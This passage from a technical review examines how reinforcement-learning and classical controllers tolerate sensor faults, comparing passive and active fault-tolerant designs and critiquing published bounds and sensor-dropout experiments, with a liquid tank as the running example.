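Raising the limit to two standard deviations would cover the bias, but it would also let the adversary falsify both flowmeters at once. The policy would then train for a plant in which instruments cannot be checked against each other, which analytical redundancy requires. A better set would allow any one reading to take any value while the rest stay correct. The general definition of *B*(*s*) permits such a set, but the smoothness penalty would then make a memoryless policy choose nearly the same valve opening for every level reading, so it could hardly control the level.

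Making the policy smoother does not remove a bias either. If the outflow depends only on the valve, the level settles only when the valve opening balances the inflow. A memoryless policy chooses that opening at one reading, so a bias in the reading shifts the settled level by the full size of the bias, as it does under a PID controller. Halving the policy's sensitivity to the reading only makes the level settle more slowly.

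Zhang and colleagues assume that the false reading depends only on the current state, which excludes a drift that grows with time. For a fixed memoryless policy, their bound still covers such drift as long as the error stays inside *B*(*s*), because the adversary's problem is an ordinary Markov decision process, in which memory brings no advantage. This guarantee does not extend to a policy with memory, since a slow drift can gradually corrupt what the policy has stored. *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations* (2026) limits the combined error over a whole run, which suits brief disturbances better than lasting faults. Measured by the usual Euclidean norm, a 20 cm bias uses up a budget of 2 m in 100 steps.

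### Missing readings as partial observations

When readings are missing, the policy can act on a belief, a probability distribution over the states that the plant might be in. Wang, He and Tan (2019), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning in POMDPs with Incomplete and Noisy Observations*, write the observation as

*x* = (*s* + noise) ⊙ *w*,

where *w* is the mask and the operator ⊙ keeps the readings marked 1 and replaces the others with a "missing" symbol. As in an observer, a model predicts the new belief and the readings that arrive correct it, here by Bayes' rule. If the belief is a normal distribution, this correction is that of a Kalman filter that leaves out the missing sensors.

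The correction is valid only if the hidden values do not influence which readings go missing. Suppose the tank has a 10 per cent chance of being dangerously full, and its level transmitter goes dead 5 per cent of the time at normal levels but 90 per cent of the time when liquid floods it. After a missing reading, the probability of a full tank is

0.1 × 0.9 / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.05) = 67 per cent.

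An algorithm that treats the loss as random would leave the probability at 10 per cent.

*Missingness-MDPs* (Wendland, Zubia and colleagues, 2026) applies the statistical theory of missing data to this problem. It proves that a controller can update its belief without the probabilities of loss if these depend only on values that it still observes, or on no values at all. The controller still needs the probabilities to plan ahead, because they determine how much information it will have later. The paper also gives algorithms that learn the probabilities from past observations when the plant's dynamics are known, with guarantees on the resulting policy. The guarantees don't cover sensors whose chance of failing depends on the value they measure, such as the flooded transmitter.

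### Learning from delayed and missing states

The dynamics are usually unknown too, and a policy must learn them from incomplete records. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Impaired Observability* (Chen, Meng and colleagues, 2023) studies how much data this learning takes. It considers *K* episodes of *H* steps in a plant with *S* possible states and *A* possible actions. In the missing-data version, the whole state either arrives or is lost. Losses are independent of the plant, and the policy's input indicates when they occur. In the delayed version, observations arrive late but in order.

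They measure regret, the total return lost over all episodes compared with the best policy that receives the same incomplete observations. Leaving out constants and logarithms, their bounds for large *K* are:

| Observations | Upper bound on regret |
|---|---|
| Delayed by fewer than *D* steps, with *D* ≤ *H* | *D*^(5/2) · √(*H*³*SAK*) |
| Missing at random, any fixed minimum arrival rate | √(*H*³*S*²*AK*) |
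| Missing at random, high arrival rate | *H*⁴ · √(*SAK*) |

All three bounds grow with the square root of *K*, so a hundred times more episodes cut the average loss per episode to a tenth. A policy without the current state must consider its last observation and every action since, and the number of such action sequences grows exponentially with the length of the gap. Chen and colleagues used the structure of the problem to keep regret from growing exponentially too. With delays, for example, every state arrives eventually, so the algorithm can learn the plant one step at a time.

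The algorithm in the second row learns only from pairs of consecutive observed states, so a low arrival rate slows learning. At an arrival rate of 90 per cent, 81 per cent of pairs are complete and the main term of the bound is multiplied by 1. At 30 per cent, only 9 per cent are complete and the term is multiplied by 11. The result in the third row requires an arrival rate above 1 − 1/*A*, which is 80 per cent for a valve with five positions and 99 per cent for one with a hundred.

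Learning that is efficient in this sense may still require intractable computation. Even with a constant delay and known dynamics, finding the best policy is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case in reasonable time. A learner with low regret may also control the plant poorly, because the best policy with missing readings may itself be poor. A delay does no harm in a plant with deterministic dynamics, because the policy can calculate the present state from an old one. In a random plant, one extra step of delay can greatly reduce the reward. Chen and colleagues construct a case in which the only reward depends on matching an action to one of two states. The observation arrives just in time with a delay of *d* steps, but with *d* + 1 steps the policy has to guess and loses half the reward on average.

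Their results also don't cover the commonest case in a plant, in which one sensor fails and the others keep working.

### A bound on the loss from missing sensors

Vogt-Lowell, Tsiligkaridis and colleagues (2026), in *When Sensors Fail*, do treat sensors separately. Each sensor, and each group of sensors that shares a cable or power supply, fails and recovers at random. The up-rate *u*ᵢ is the long-run share of time for which sensor *i* delivers a reading. When it fails, a zero replaces its reading. The theorem bounds the expected discounted loss:

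expected loss ≤ *L*_Q *L*_π / (1 − *γ*) · Σᵢ (1 − *u*ᵢ) *h*ᵢ.

Here *h*ᵢ is the mean absolute value of signal *i*. *L*_π bounds how far the action distribution moves per unit of change in the observation, and *L*_Q bounds how much the expected future return changes per unit of change in the action.

In the proof, replacing a reading with zero changes the observation by the size of that reading. This changes the action by at most *L*_π times that size, which changes the future return by at most *L*_Q times the change in action. Sensor *i* is down for a fraction 1 − *u*ᵢ of the time, so weighting its loss by that fraction gives the average loss per step. Summing the discounted losses over time steps gives the factor 1/(1 − *γ*).

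Take ten sensors with a mean signal size of 0.8, *L*_Q *L*_π = 0.5 and *γ* = 0.99. With an up-rate of 0.99, the bound is

0.5/0.01 × 10 × 0.01 × 0.8 = 4.

If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the greatest possible return is 100, so a loss of at most 4 is a useful guarantee. In their simulations, Vogt-Lowell and colleagues used failure settings that give an up-rate of 0.61. The bound is then

0.5/0.01 × 10 × 0.39 × 0.8 = 156,

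which is empty, since no policy can lose more than 100. With these numbers, the bound is informative only if each sensor works more than 75 per cent of the time.

The theorem also bounds only an average, so the bound is 4 whether ten sensors fail together 1 per cent of the time or fail separately at that rate, although a joint failure is much more dangerous. For a single run, the theorem adds a term that grows with the largest possible signals and with the time it takes for the effect of the system's past to fade. Even if no signal ever exceeded 0.8 and that effect faded in one step, this term would add 97 to the bound of 4 at 95 per cent confidence. The guarantee for a single run is therefore useless even at an up-rate of 0.99.

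The smoothness constants are as questionable as the up-rate. The value 0.5 is only an illustration, and a deterministic policy that switches a valve fully open or shut at a threshold has no finite *L*_π. *L*_Q can also be large, because it measures the effect of one action on about 100 steps of future reward.

The theorem covers only readings replaced by zero, but the same argument works for biased readings if the size of the bias replaces the size of the missing signal. With a permanent bias of two standard deviations in one sensor, the possible loss is 0.5/0.01 × 2 = 100, which is the entire possible return. The theorem also assumes a policy that reads only the current observation, so it cannot explain the results of the tested Transformer policies, which use past observations and a mask.

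The most serious difficulty is the assumption that failures are independent of the plant's state. Field records can show whether the state causes failures, but even if it never does, failures change the state. Suppose the tank loses its level reading while the inflow is 6 m³ per hour too high. If the policy treats the zero as a normal level and leaves the valve alone, the level rises by 60 cm in an hour. With a standard deviation of 10 cm, the missing signal is then 6, not 0.8. High levels and missing readings now occur together, which contradicts the assumption.

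Each term in the sum compares the future return after an action based on all readings with the future return after an action based on the incomplete ones, assuming that every reading is available from the next step on. By a standard identity in reinforcement learning, these terms add up to the true loss of return only if they are averaged over the states the plant visits *while its sensors are failing*. The theorem instead takes *h*ᵢ from the policy's stationary state distribution and assumes that this distribution is independent of the mask. This assumption is plausible if the states come from a plant with all its sensors working, but then the sum leaves out the damage that builds up during an outage. A bound of 4 is therefore credible for short, rare gaps that barely change the plant's state, but much less credible for a long outage, such as a cable that stays cut for an hour.

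## Fixed controllers compared with controllers that change after a fault

A cut cable or a jammed float can leave a controller without an accurate reading for days. A passive design handles the fault with the same fixed controller it uses in normal operation, whereas an active design detects or estimates the fault and changes the controller or its inputs.

### What each design gives up

Jiang (2005), in *Fault-tolerant Control Systems*, argues that a passive controller has to be conservative because the same settings must keep the plant stable under every fault the designer has listed. Suppose the level in the example tank must never exceed 2.20 m, and the level sensor may read up to 20 cm too low. A passive design has to hold the reading at 2.00 m at all times, which gives up 2 m³ of storage for a fault that may occur once in ten years. An active design that reliably detects errors above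 2 cm could run at 2.18 m, but it would still need the passive margin for errors it can't detect, such as a slow drift.

Designing a passive controller for a longer list of faults makes it less effective against each one, and it is not guaranteed to tolerate faults that are not on the list. An active design can perform better in normal operation and handle some unforeseen faults, but it has limited time to find the fault and respond. Jiang cites a 1979 DC-10 accident in which the pilot had about 15 seconds to react. A late diagnosis can destabilise the plant, and a wrong one can do more harm than no diagnosis. Jiang notes that much of the research on active designs assumed a perfect model of the faulty plant, which engineers rarely have.

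Jiang and Yu (2012), in *Fault-tolerant control systems*, compared passive controllers, which stay fixed, with active ones, which change after a fault. Saied, Lussier and colleagues (2019), in *Active versus passive fault-tolerant control of a redundant multirotor UAV*, tried both on the same eight-rotor drone. Their passive controller handled actuator failures without any fault information, while their active one needed information about which actuators had failed before it could shift the work to the healthy ones.

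Some designs combine the two. A passive controller keeps the plant stable while the active part identifies the fault. Jiang describes one such framework, in which the plant stays stable whatever the diagnosis and a correct diagnosis only improves performance.

### Replacing the reading and keeping the controller

An active design can leave the controller alone and replace its input. Engineers call the replacement a virtual sensor. On the tank, it works as follows:

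1. While the level sensor is healthy, the PID controller uses its reading. An observer runs alongside and corrects its own prediction with the same reading.
2. The residual exceeds the alarm threshold, and a comparison with another instrument shows that the level sensor is at fault.
3. The observer goes back to its last estimate from before the fault, adds up the flows since then, and ignores the level sensor from now on.
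4. A software switch sends this estimate to the PID controller in place of the reading. The controller keeps its setpoint and its three constants.
5. After the repair, the switch restores the real reading.

The estimate is usable only for a limited time. A flowmeter error of 0.1 m³ per hour shifts it by 10 mm an hour, so if the process can tolerate an error of 10 cm, the technicians have ten hours to repair the sensor.

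A virtual sensor suits a learned controller well, because the policy keeps receiving the kind of input it had in training. Wafi (2026), in *Learning-Oriented Fault-Tolerant Control for UAVs with Time-Varying Fault Estimation*, uses a close relative of this method on a simulated quadcopter. A policy trained without faults controls the yaw (rotation about the vertical axis), and PID controllers do the rest. An observer estimates the sensor fault, and the software subtracts it:

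corrected reading = reading − estimated fault.

Wafi proves that the estimation error vanishes if the fault is constant and nothing disturbs the drone. The error stays within a bound if the fault changes slowly and disturbances are limited.

The proof assumes that the observer can tell the fault from the drone's true state, and the paper gives a rank test for this assumption. The paper's linearised model, with altitude and three angles as the measurements, fails the test for every constant sensor bias, for the same reason as the tank. The observer could still attribute a sudden 1 m jump in the altitude reading to the sensor, because a real drone cannot climb 1 m between two readings, but that limit is not part of the proof.

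### Detection delay against false switches

An active design that switches to a virtual sensor or another controller needs an alarm threshold, but Wafi's design continuously subtracts the estimated fault, so it doesn't need one. Suppose the residual on the tank has Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 4 mm, the detector checks the residual once a minute, and a fault makes the level reading drift by 2 mm a minute.

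| Threshold | False alarms | Time for the drift to reach the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 8 mm | 66 a day | 4 minutes |
| 12 mm | 4 a day | 6 minutes |
| 16 mm | 1 in 11 days | 8 minutes |
| 20 mm | 1 in 3.3 years | 10 minutes |

If every alarm switched the controller to the virtual sensor for an hour, a threshold of 8 mm would keep a fault-free tank on estimated readings for most of the day. Raising the threshold to 20 mm nearly eliminates the false switches but delays detection by six minutes, in which the drift adds 12 mm. The tank can easily tolerate that, but in an unstable plant whose deviations grow by 25 per cent per time step, a delay of six steps would almost quadruple them.

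A better rule can reduce the trade-off between false alarms and delay. If the detector requires two residuals in a row beyond 12 mm on the same side, false alarms fall to about one in 190 days, and the delay is about seven minutes. This is faster and more reliable than a single check at 16 mm.

This arithmetic treats the residual of a healthy tank as pure noise, but the residual can also drift. If an observer relies on the flowmeters alone, the flowmeter error of 0.1 m³ per hour pushes its residual past 20 mm in two hours, even with no fault in the level sensor. A higher threshold only delays this false alarm, and repeated checks don't help because the error persists from one minute to the next.

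### Where learned controllers fit

Learned controllers fit this scheme according to what reaches the policy.

| Input to the policy | Type of design | Does an operator learn of the fault? |
|---|---|---|
| Current readings only, after training on random faults | Passive | No |
| Current readings and a memory of earlier ones | Between passive and active | No |
| Readings and a mask | Active for announced faults, passive for silent ones | Only of announced faults |
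| Readings and a fault estimate | Active | Yes, if the control room displays the estimate |
| Readings that an observer has corrected | Active, with an unchanged policy | Yes, if the control room displays the correction |

A policy with a mask works like an active controller even though its weights never change, because the mask selects a different rule for each combination of working sensors. Three sensors give eight combinations, so the network does the job of eight stored controllers and a selector. Jiang lists such a pool of ready-made controllers as one way to build an active system.

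A policy with memory could work out from past readings and actions that a sensor has failed, and change its behaviour without raising an alarm. Whether it learns to do this depends on its training. Castan and Olivarez-Mendez tested this in *Privileged Critic Training Enables Sensor-Free Thruster Fault Adaptation in End-to-End RL* (2026), using a simulated floating robot with eight thrusters, up to four of which could be weak, dead or stuck open. Their training algorithm uses a second network, the critic, which predicts future reward to help judge each action. In the main design, the critic received the true condition of every thruster during training, but the policy never did.

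With four failed thrusters, the policy with memory reached its target in 70.2 per cent of episodes, and a memoryless policy with the same kind of critic in 66.4 per cent. Policies with memory but without the informed critic managed 4.0 per cent at most, although they had trained on the same faults. Most of the tolerance therefore came from the critic, and an essentially passive policy did well. (The paper also gives 4.8 per cent for an ordinary policy, but it is inconsistent about whether that policy saw faults in training.)

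In the same experiment, a policy that received the true fault state at every step succeeded in 82.4 per cent of episodes, so perfect and instant diagnosis added 12 percentage points. The gain was 28 points for dead thrusters alone and less than 3 for weakened ones. A learned, readable fault estimate instead lowered success to about 59 per cent. The same network with a meaningless estimate from an untrained estimator reached 64.4 per cent, so roughly half of the 11-point loss came from making the estimate readable.

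Passive control would probably handle sensor faults less well than these thruster results suggest. When a thruster fails, the robot still measures its position correctly, so even a memoryless policy can keep pushing if the robot has not arrived. A biased position sensor would indicate that the robot had arrived when it had not.

### Adding a fault estimator

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Fault Tolerant Control for Autonomous Surface Vehicles via Model Reference Reinforcement Learning*, do deal with a sensor fault. Their design, from Sun Yat-sen University and TU Delft, steers a simulated vessel whose gyro gives a false rate of turn. The command to the vessel is a sum,

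*u* = *u*_b + *u*_l,

where *u*_b comes from a conventional baseline controller and *u*_l from a learned policy. The baseline controller rests on a simplified linear model of the vessel, and the policy compensates for model errors and sensor faults.

The fault observer starts from the difference *e*_y between the measured speeds and those of the simplified model. It smooths this difference into a signal *ê*:

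d*ê*/d*t* = *Hê* + *N*(*u*_b − *u*_m) + *L*(*e*_y − *ê*).

*H* and *N* describe the simplified vessel, *u*_m is the baseline control law's command for the model, and *L* is the observer gain. The policy receives *ê*, the baseline command and the difference between the model's state and the measured state, so it can respond differently to healthy and faulty conditions instead of always acting as if the worst case applied.

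However, *ê* also changes when the simplified model is wrong about the vessel. The observer's stability proof avoids this problem by assuming that the learned policy already cancels all model error. Without that assumption, an unmodelled force on the hull can look like a gyro fault.

A newer controller, *FT-WBC* (Zhong, Mai and colleagues, 2026), has run on a physical robot, though it handles faults in the actuators, not the sensors. The robot has four legs and carries an arm. A neural network takes the last five observations of the legs, sampled 50 times per second, and outputs a fault probability for each of the 12 leg joints. During training, the simulator supplies the correct answers. The leg policy uses the probabilities to adapt its gait, and another module keeps the body from leaning on the damaged leg. In one simulated test, the network settled on the right joint within about 0.05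 seconds, or two to three control steps.

When a joint lost all its power in simulation, the robot stayed upright in 80.8 per cent of trials on average. Without the estimator, the figure was 52.5 per cent, even though the posture module in that variant received the true fault labels. The team transferred the controller to the real robot without further training, and the robot picked up and placed an object while one of its hip joints had failed.

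An estimator helped the walking robot by 28 points but hurt the floating robot, perhaps partly because the floating robot's faults were harder to diagnose. The walking robot's estimator only had to identify which joint had failed. The floating robot's had to estimate 16 continuous quantities, including the thrust from stuck-open valves, which Castan and Olivarez-Mendez think motion data alone may not reveal. A sensor bias that leaves no residual would be at least as hard to estimate.

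### When training on faults makes a policy worse

Training on random faults can also make a policy perform worse. *Cerebellar-Inspired Residual Control for Fault Recovery* (Jayasinghe, Gontero and colleagues, 2026) compared policies on simulated robots with weakened actuators, extra joint damping or higher ground friction. All the policies used soft actor-critic (SAC), a common training algorithm. One trained without faults and another with them. A third also trained with faults and received a running estimate of the robot's changed dynamics, which makes it active. The table gives average scores for two of the robots.

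| Robot and fault | Trained without faults | Trained with faults | With estimated dynamics |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, weak actuators | 3,612 | 3,093 | 7,548 |
| HalfCheetah, extra damping | 5,093 | 3,491 | 8,810 |
| Humanoid, weak actuators | 8,168 | 11,620 | 5,754 |
| Humanoid, extra damping | 10,108 | 12,597 | 7,790 |

The ranking reverses between the two robots. Across all three robots and three faults, the fault-trained policy scored below the ordinary one in three of nine comparisons, and the policy with the estimate did so in seven. Scores varied widely between runs, and the gap between the fault-trained and ordinary policies exceeded the ordinary policy's standard deviation only on HalfCheetah with extra damping, where the fault-trained policy scored lower. One possible explanation is Jiang's argument about conservative controllers, which is that a single network that has to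 work for many versions of a robot may not work well for any of them.

Jayasinghe and colleagues' method leaves the ordinary policy frozen and adds a correction when the reward stays low. It raised the HalfCheetah score with weak actuators from 3,612 to 7,239. But it calculates the correction from measured joint positions and the reward, so a biased joint sensor would make it correct an error that did not exist. They did not test sensor faults.

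### Diagnosis, repair and the operator

The best argument for passive control is that it doesn't depend on diagnosing the fault correctly. An active controller cannot respond to a constant bias that leaves no residual, but a safety margin on the tank still prevents an overflow. A passive controller also never switches because of a false alarm.

The best argument for active control is that detecting a fault can prompt technicians to repair it sooner. Suppose a tank has two level sensors, each of which fails at random about once in five years, and a policy that copes so well with one failure that nobody notices it. If technicians find failed sensors only at an annual inspection, the chance that the second sensor fails before they replace the first is about 9 per cent. With an alarm and a repair within a day, it is about 0.05 per cent. A policy that tolerates faults without raising an alarm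 can hide a plant's deterioration, and people are already bad at recording instrument faults, as the missing entries in Buncefield's defects log show.

A plant could also run a passive policy and send the detector's alarms only to the operators, leaving the controller unchanged. A false alarm would then lead to an unnecessary technician's visit instead of disturbing the process, so the plant could set a lower detection threshold. This works only if the policy can tolerate the fault until the technician arrives.

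## Simulation experiments: hiding and corrupting sensors during training

Many researchers train a policy to tolerate sensor faults by corrupting its readings in a simulator. This method is easy to add to most reinforcement learning algorithms. How well it works depends on details such as how long each simulated fault lasts and which number replaces a lost reading.

### The training procedure

Liu, Siravuru and colleagues (2017), in *Learning End-to-end Multimodal Sensor Policies for Autonomous Navigation*, named the method Sensor Dropout. Ordinary dropout switches off random units inside a neural network during training, whereas sensor dropout switches off whole sensors. A general version, which also covers false readings, works as follows:

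1. At the start of an episode, the program draws a fault at random: which sensors it affects, and whether they go silent or give false numbers. Some episodes have no fault.
2. The program draws the time at which the fault starts and how long it lasts.
3. At each step, the simulator computes the true reading *o*ᵢ of every sensor, and the program turns it into *m*ᵢ*o*ᵢ + (1 − *m*ᵢ)*c*ᵢ + *b*ᵢ. Here *m*ᵢ is 1 if the reading arrives and 0 if it is lost, *c*ᵢ is the substitute for a lost reading, and *b*ᵢ is an added error.
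4. The program may append the mask, the list of all the *m*ᵢ, to the readings.
5. The policy chooses an action from these inputs. The simulator applies the action to the true state and computes the reward from the true state.
6. After a batch of steps, the learning algorithm updates the policy.

Liu, Siravuru and colleagues used a car-racing simulator with three groups of sensors: speed and position, a laser scanner, and a camera. During training, they randomly chose one of the seven combinations that leave at least one group working and hid the rest. They multiplied the remaining inputs by the total number of inputs divided by the number remaining, to keep the total signal at its usual size.

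With all sensors working, the final policies scored slightly lower than policies trained without dropout. *World Model Robustness via Surprise Recognition* (2025) found instead that, on six driving and navigation tasks, learning started more slowly but the final scores were as good or slightly better.

### How long a fault lasts

Suppose the inflow to the example tank is 6 m³ per hour too high, so the level rises by 1 cm a minute. If each level reading has a 30 per cent chance of disappearing, independently of the others, the average gap lasts 1.4 minutes. A policy can learn to leave the valve alone and wait, because the level hardly moves before the next reading. If the level sensor is missing for a whole episode, waiting doesn't work, and the policy has to learn to use the flowmeters to match the outflow to the inflow.

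Hiding a sensor for whole episodes means the policy never trains on the moment of failure, when it still has a recent level reading to build on. A fault that starts partway through the episode and then persists would teach the policy both to use that recent reading and to keep operating without the sensor, provided the policy has a memory.

Randomly hiding even a large share of sensor values can give a policy almost no practice with dead sensors. In *Masked Sensory-Temporal Attention for Sensor Generalization in Quadruped Locomotion*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained a policy for a four-legged robot on 49 readings from each of the last 15 time steps. In the stage of training that affected the results most, they hid half of these 735 values at random, so a given reading had a 1 in 32,768 chance of being hidden at all 15 steps. In later tests without whole types of sensor data, the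 policy performed well without joint velocities or foot contacts, but depended more on joint positions and the direction of gravity.

*Do Better Imagined Rollouts Mean Better Robot Control?* (2026) compared models trained on different distributions of outage length. Training on the outage lengths used in the test gave no consistent advantage. Training on longer outages helped when several sensing problems occurred together, but it could reduce performance when an outage was the only problem.

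### What replaces a lost reading

A zero that replaces a missing level reading means different things depending on the scale. In metres, it means an empty tank, and a policy acting on it would close the valve. Most programs first standardise each reading by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. Zero then means the average level, about 2.00 m, so a missing reading is indistinguishable from an average one. The mask removes this ambiguity because (0, 1, 1) marks the level as missing, whatever number replaces it.

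The last valid reading is a better substitute at first, but it becomes outdated. On the tank with too much inflow, it is wrong by 1 cm after a minute and by 60 cm after an hour. According to *Benchmarking Sensor Robustness in Plasma Diagnostic Models* (2026), most industrial sensor systems repeat the last value when a reading is unavailable. In a real plant, a policy trained with zeros as the substitute could therefore receive repeated values, which were absent from its training.

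A network that accepts any number of inputs, such as a transformer, can leave out missing ones. Liu, Zhang and colleagues compared leaving out missing values with replacing them with a learned placeholder. They scored both versions against a teacher policy that had access to the simulator's true state. The version that left values out earned 97 per cent of the teacher's reward with complete readings and 94 per cent with half of them missing. The placeholder version earned 82 per cent with half missing but only 30 per cent with complete readings, probably because it had come to depend on placeholders being present. This is a good reason to include healthy episodes in training.

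### Lost joint sensors and cameras

*Simple Masked Training Strategies Yield Control Policies That Are Robust to Sensor Failure* (Peri, Pandit and colleagues, 2024) tests sensor dropout on simulated robots and a real one. For each training batch, the program picks a random subset of the sensors, never all of them, and drops each sensor in the subset with a fixed probability. It appends a mask to the readings from joint sensors and similar instruments, and removes missing camera images from the input of a transformer.

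Their first tests used a simulated two-legged walker with seven sensors, and Cassie, a two-legged robot with four sensors that could fail. They compared their sensor-dropout policy with an ordinary policy that received zeros for the failed sensor, and with one that received estimates from a separate network. On the walker, the ordinary policy did well when the lost sensor hardly mattered, but its worst return was 5 to 20 times lower than its best. The estimates narrowed this gap, but the sensor-dropout policy still did better on average.

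On simulated Cassie, the estimates were accurate for the first 5 to 10 steps but quickly became worse at around 15 to 20, and the robot fell after about 250. Peri and colleagues suggest that small errors in the estimates led to unusual movements, which put the robot in states that were rare in the estimator's training data, where its errors were larger. An estimator can therefore look accurate on recorded data and still fail once its output drives the controller.

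They also trained simulated robot arms with four image sources: colour and depth from a camera on the robot, and colour and depth from a camera beside it. The table gives average success rates. The "reconstruction" method also used sensor dropout but had to redraw the missing images.

| Task | Nothing lost, ordinary policy | One source lost, no dropout in training | One source lost, reconstruction | One source lost, dropout and transformer |
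|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up a cube | 100% | 17% | 72% | 86% |
| Stack cubes | 96% | 15% | 72% | 82% |
| Pick up household objects | 83% | 18% | 62% | 79% |
| Open a drawer | 81% | 19% | 70% | 79% |
| Open a door | 76% | 28% | 65% | 77% |

The policies in the second and fourth columns of figures used the same type of network, so the large difference between them comes from the training. The type of network also made a difference in a separate test on three tasks, where the transformer's success rate was on average 93 per cent higher than that of a simpler network also trained with dropout.

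The trials on the real Cassie used four encoders, which measure the angles and speeds of the shin and tarsus joints in both legs. The robot had to walk 2.43 m at 0.25 m per second, which should take 9.7 seconds, and turn once on the spot, which should take 24 seconds.

| Sensors lost | Ordinary policy: walk, turn | Policy with sensor dropout: walk, turn |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.0 s, 25.0 s | 10.1 s, 25.1 s |
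| Left tarsus | 12.0 s, 30.0 s | 7.8 s, 25.8 s |
| Left shin | Failed | 9.3 s, 25.2 s |
| All four | Failed | 7.7 s, 25.4 s |

The policy stayed upright without any of the four encoders and needed no further training on the robot. It was less precise at following the speed command, walking about 27 per cent too fast with all four encoders missing, although the ordinary policy was also 22 per cent too fast with every sensor working. Each figure is an average of only two trials.

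The choice of sensors also made the task easier. Peri and colleagues never removed a sensor on a motor-driven joint or one that the low-level controller needed, so the motors kept their own feedback. In a plant, the sensor that fails may be the one in the feedback loop, like the tank's level sensor. Peri and colleagues also assumed that something else had already detected the failure. The Cassie trials are therefore good evidence that tolerance of detected sensor losses can carry over from simulation to a machine, but they provide no evidence about undetected faults.

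### Memory against flickering sensors

Vogt-Lowell and colleagues, whose theorem bounds the return lost to missing sensors, also tested how much memory helps. They used PPO to train policies on four simulated robots: HalfCheetah, Hopper, Walker2d and Ant. They report eight types of policy but name only seven: a memoryless network, three recurrent or state-space networks (GRU, LRU and LinOSS), and three based on transformers (a plain Transformer, UniTS and GTrXL). Recurrent and state-space networks compress the past into a running summary, whereas the plain Transformer has direct access to each recent observation. They replaced missing readings with zeros and also gave every policy a mask.

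Each type of network trained for a million steps in each of eight runs, once with complete readings and once with failures. With complete readings, the memoryless network often scored highest, because a single observation already contained nearly everything it needed. With failures, every type performed worse, and the memoryless network lost the most on average. The plain Transformer had the highest median score on all four robots, while most other networks with memory did little or no better than the memoryless one.

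How far this result applies to real outages depends on the failure settings. The readings fell into three groups, and each group switched between working and failed at random. A working group failed with probability 0.55 per step, and a failed one recovered with probability 0.90. Individual sensors could also fail, but only with probability 0.01. The average group outage therefore lasted

1/0.90 = 1.1 steps,

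and the correlation between a group's status at one step and the next was

1 − 0.55 − 0.90 = −0.45.

A negative correlation means failure now makes failure at the next step less likely. Such sensors flicker, although the paper describes its failures as persistent. The same failure model can produce long outages if its probabilities are changed, as the right-hand column shows.

| | Settings in the paper | Slow failures, same availability |
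|---|---|---|
| Chance that a working group fails, per step | 0.55 | 0.0061 |
| Chance that a failed group recovers, per step | 0.90 | 0.01 |
| Share of time in which a group works | 62% | 62% |
| Average outage | 1.1 steps | 100 steps |
| Correlation between successive steps | −0.45 | +0.98 |
| Share of steps at which both the current and the previous reading are missing | 4% | 38% |

With the paper's settings, a policy that remembers only the previous observation lacks a recent reading from a given group 4 per cent of the time. On the tank, with one step a minute, only one group outage in 1,000 would last longer than three minutes. The experiment shows that a Transformer can fill short gaps from memory, which is useful for a bad wireless connection. Memory would not help for long after a cable is cut, because the last good reading would soon be too old to use.

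The appendix gives no other failure settings, and the policies trained with failures faced the same settings in the test. The paper also calls 60 per cent the effective recovery rate, but its formula gives 81 per cent. The 60 per cent figure matches the share of time a sensor works, which is 61 per cent when individual failures are included.

The word "drift" in the paper's full title is also misleading, because the policies encountered missing readings, which a mask marked, and never a bias that grew over time.

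### When the whole observation disappears

The experiments so far usually left the controller with some readings. *MEMBOT* (Noronha and Liang, 2025) studied a harder case in which all 39 inputs to the controller of a simulated robot arm can become zero together at any step, independently of other steps. The network first learns from expert demonstrations to summarise past observations and to reconstruct the current one from that summary. A policy for each task then learns to act on the summary.

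The table compares the success rates of their state-space version and a memoryless policy when observations arrive at 100, 80 and 50 per cent of the steps.

| Task | With memory: 100%, 80%, 50% | Without memory: 100%, 80%, 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Slide a plate | 95, 45, 9 | 46, 24, 1 |
| Press a handle | 82, 62, 7 | 39, 20, 1 |
| Close a drawer | 54, 58, 62 | 64, 55, 37 |

According to its abstract, MEMBOT keeps up to 80 per cent of its best performance when half of the observations are missing. It did so only on the drawer-closing task, and kept less than 10 per cent on the other two. Closing a drawer evidently requires few observations, since the success rate rose slightly as more of them went missing.

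On the plate task, memory raised the success rate at every level of availability but did not make the policy more tolerant of moderate losses. When 20 per cent of the observations were missing, the policy with memory kept 47 per cent of its original success rate, and the policy without memory kept 51 per cent. On the handle task, memory did improve tolerance, and the policy with memory kept 76 per cent of its success rate compared with 52 per cent without it. At 50 per cent availability, success rates on both tasks collapsed, even though the gaps averaged only two steps.

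The training may explain part of this. The paper describes hiding observations during training but also lists training at different observation rates as future work, so it is unclear how often observations were missing during training. Some tasks may also need more readings. Wang and colleagues tested several methods on a simulated double pendulum, including a recurrent network and repeating the last value, and none worked well when many readings were missing. An upright pendulum is unstable, so estimation errors grow during every gap.

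### The sensor that random dropout misses

Training on random failures can produce a policy that has a good average score but fails without one particular sensor. Suppose a policy with 105 inputs scores 5,000 when any one of 104 inputs is missing and zero when the remaining one is. Its average over all single failures is 4,952, less than 1 per cent below 5,000.

Stahlhofen, Hermes and colleagues (2026), in *ADMISSABLE*, looked for such weak spots. Instead of an adversary that changes every reading slightly, they used one that hides a single input for an entire episode, with a zero in its place and a mask to announce the loss. The aim is to find the policy with the best return when its most important input is missing:

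max over π of min over *i* of (return of π without input *i*).

Every 5,000 training steps, the program estimates the policy's return without each input in turn. It then hides each input with a probability inversely proportional to that return. If the tank policy earned 100 without the level sensor and 400 without either flowmeter, the level sensor would be missing in 67 per cent of the next episodes and each flowmeter in 17 per cent. The program chooses randomly because always hiding the input whose loss lowers the return most could make training unstable and reduce the policy's ability to work without the others.

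Stahlhofen and colleagues compared adversarial training with uniform random dropout on Hopper, Walker and Ant, which have 11, 17 and 105 inputs. Over five runs for each task, adversarial training gave a better worst-case return on all three robots, and the advantage grew with the number of inputs. On Ant, the policy trained with uniform dropout did extremely badly without its most important input. One likely reason is that uniform dropout hides any given input in only about 1 per cent of Ant's episodes, so the policy rarely trains without it.

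A plant with hundreds of instruments could easily have the same problem, so an average over random failures is a poor safety test. Testing the loss of each input on its own is practical in a simulator. Testing combinations soon takes much more computing time, since 105 inputs form 5,460 pairs, and Stahlhofen and colleagues tested only single losses. One broken device can also remove several inputs at once, so a plant should list possible failures by device, cable and power supply rather than by input.

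### Training on false readings

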